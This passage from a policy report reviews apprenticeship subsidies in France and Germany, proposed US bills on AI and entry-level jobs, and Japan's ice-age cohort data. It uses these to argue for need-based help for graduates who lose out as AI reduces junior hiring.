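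The largest recent test was in France, which in July 2020 began paying employers up to €8,000 for each new apprentice, at any level up to a master's degree. Comparing firms with more and fewer than 250 staff, France Stratégie (2024) estimated that every additional €1,000 raised apprentice employment by 7.2 percent. OFCE, a Paris research institute, calculated that the payment created 252,000 of the 458,000 apprenticeship jobs added after it began. In another analysis, OFCE concluded that the remaining jobs, about 210,000, would have existed anyway, though not as apprenticeships, and often under another kind of work-study contract.

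The payment created many jobs, but not mainly for those who needed them most. Apprentices increasingly came from higher education. DG Trésor, the French Treasury, compared apprentices with students who took the same qualification in a classroom. Among young people who left education in 2021 with a basic vocational certificate, 63 percent of apprentices had a job 18 months later, against 36 percent of classroom students. At master's level the difference was small. Employers choose their apprentices, so part of the gap at certificate level reflects whom they chose.

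OFCE estimates that France spent €24.9 billion on apprenticeship in 2023, or €26,000 per apprentice. France compétences' *Rapport sur l'usage des fonds de la formation professionnelle* (2026) reports that more contracts are now ending early, especially in higher education. The government has since reduced its support slightly, and new contracts fell by 4.9 percent in 2025, the first drop since 2017 (Coquet, 2026, *L'apprentissage sous pression*). Such a small fall suggests many employers wanted apprentices even at a somewhat higher price.

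Germany spends much less on each apprentice than France, and it tied its main emergency payment to how many apprentices a firm usually took. From August 2020, small and medium-sized firms hit hard by Covid could claim €2,000 for each new apprentice if they kept up their usual numbers, and €3,000 for each one above that. A flat payment like France's gives firms the same amount for an additional apprentice as for one of their usual number.

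In both the French and British results, subsidies helped people with advanced qualifications least, but those results come from periods when most graduates found work without help. If AI keeps many more graduates out of work, fewer subsidized places will go to people who would have found work anyway, and the same payment could be better value, though nobody can test this until it happens. For now, the evidence supports paying for extra training places, preferably in fields that graduates have been shown to be struggling to enter.

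### Bills about AI and first jobs

American politicians have begun to propose such payments with AI in mind. Under *The SKILL Act*, from Representative Sam Liccardo of California, an employer that pays for a course run by a college or registered apprenticeship would get a $2,500 tax credit for each student who completes it and another $2,500 for each graduate it hires. The bill's stated justification is that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. It would allot $500 million a year, enough for 100,000 people if employers hired everyone they trained. By comparison, American colleges award about two million bachelor's degrees a year.

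The credit resembles a sector program, because the employer has put money into the course and has a reason to recruit from it. But an employer can collect the hiring half of the credit for someone it would have hired anyway, and it can use the course to train people for an existing vacancy. $2,500 is small compared with the cost of supervising someone for a year, so the credit is more likely to change close decisions than to bring back training that a firm has dropped.

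Another bill, proposed by Senator Young (2026), addresses supervision. It isn't specific to AI, and would give employers in registered apprenticeship programs a payroll tax credit toward the wages of both mentors and apprentices. The credit is refundable, so a young firm that makes no profit could also claim it. MeriTalk reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler have proposed a credit for AI training, including workshops and courses on writing prompts. Displaced workers in Washington State gained least from the less technical courses, and a prompting course may be out of date within a few model releases.

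A bill from Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona would charge the companies that gain most from AI and put the money in a federal trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities (Senator Mark Kelly, *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026). Supporters say the fund would pay for job training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net (Senator Mark Kelly, *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act*, 2026). A common fund partly solves the poaching problem, since a firm contributes whether or not it trains anyone. The benefit to graduates would depend on whether the training is more like WorkAdvance or a list of courses. Adding a credential to paid work is sensible, because Britain's Kickstart participants left with little that a later employer in a skilled field could check.

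Other bills would gather information first. New Jersey State Senator Andrew Zwicker wants companies to report job cuts due to AI and would reward those that retrain staff (Bergeron, 2026, *Zwicker pitches AI jobs bill*). New York's legislature has sent the governor a broader bill that would make private employers report how AI affects their workforce, according to Senator Michelle Hinchey's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Hinchey was still calling for the governor's signature in late August. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reports that two U.S. senators, one from each party, are also pressing for better data.

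A count of job cuts would miss most of the harm to graduates, because a firm can cancel its graduate intake without laying anyone off. A report on hires by age and experience would show the drop in hiring. Rewards for retraining existing staff also don't help graduates who were never hired, and they may make it easier for a firm to do without newcomers, as German factories did when they moved machine operators to other tasks.

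South Korea has chosen broad help for young people. Its "Youth New Deal" includes training, work experience, financial aid and support for those returning to the job market (Lee, 2026, *Korea unveils 'Youth New Deal' to tackle youth unemployment*).

### Help by class or by need

The alternative is to help anyone who loses out, whatever year they graduated. In October 2026, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon and other Democrats introduced a bill to do this through unemployment insurance. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that the bill would set national minimum standards, cover more kinds of workers and allow benefits for 52 weeks, twice the usual maximum, when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent.

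The long benefits would probably never start in the situation today's graduates face. The overall unemployment rate was 4.1 percent in June 2026, and recent graduates are too small a share of the workforce to push it to 8.5 percent by themselves. The wider coverage matters more to them, provided it includes people who have never had a job, though a graduate who settles for a worse job would still get nothing.

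Japan's experience is the strongest argument against singling out particular graduating classes. The table gives Kondo's figures on how male high school graduates were doing 10 to 12 years after leaving school.

| Left school | In regular jobs | Average annual income |
|---|---|---|
| 1987–92 | 74.7% | ¥3.11 million |
| 1993–98 | 69.5% | ¥2.96 million |
| 1999–2004 | 62.9% | ¥2.65 million |
| 2005–09 | 63.9% | ¥2.72 million |

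The men in the last row missed the official ice age by a few years, but they did about as badly as the men just above them and worse than the men who graduated from 1993 to 1998, who qualified for help. A program for the ice-age classes therefore excluded people with the same problem, and included a majority who, in Kondo's view, will be able to support others in old age. She recommends help for whoever needs it, and continued job support for the classes that followed, in their thirties and forties. The government has gone part of the way by opening its programs to neighboring generations since 2025.

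Anyone designing a program for the "AI classes" would have the same difficulty. It isn't clear whether the trouble started with the class of 2021, 2023 or 2024, and if AI keeps reducing junior hiring, later classes will be affected too. A government could avoid choosing between classes by offering training places to anyone who left education in the past five years and hasn't found work that uses their education. Each new class would qualify automatically, and nobody would have to wait until 40 for help. The rule would also help people whom employers pass over for the next year's graduates.

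Targeting aid by need also makes limited money go further. Suppose a class of 100,000 includes 10,000 people who each lose $50,000, and a government has $100 million to spend. It could give $1,000 to everyone in the class or $10,000 to each person who lost out. But a government can tell that someone is poor more easily than that she would have earned more had she graduated in another year. A would-be programmer who manages a shop on an average salary may have lost as much as anyone in her class, and a program based only on low income or joblessness would miss her.
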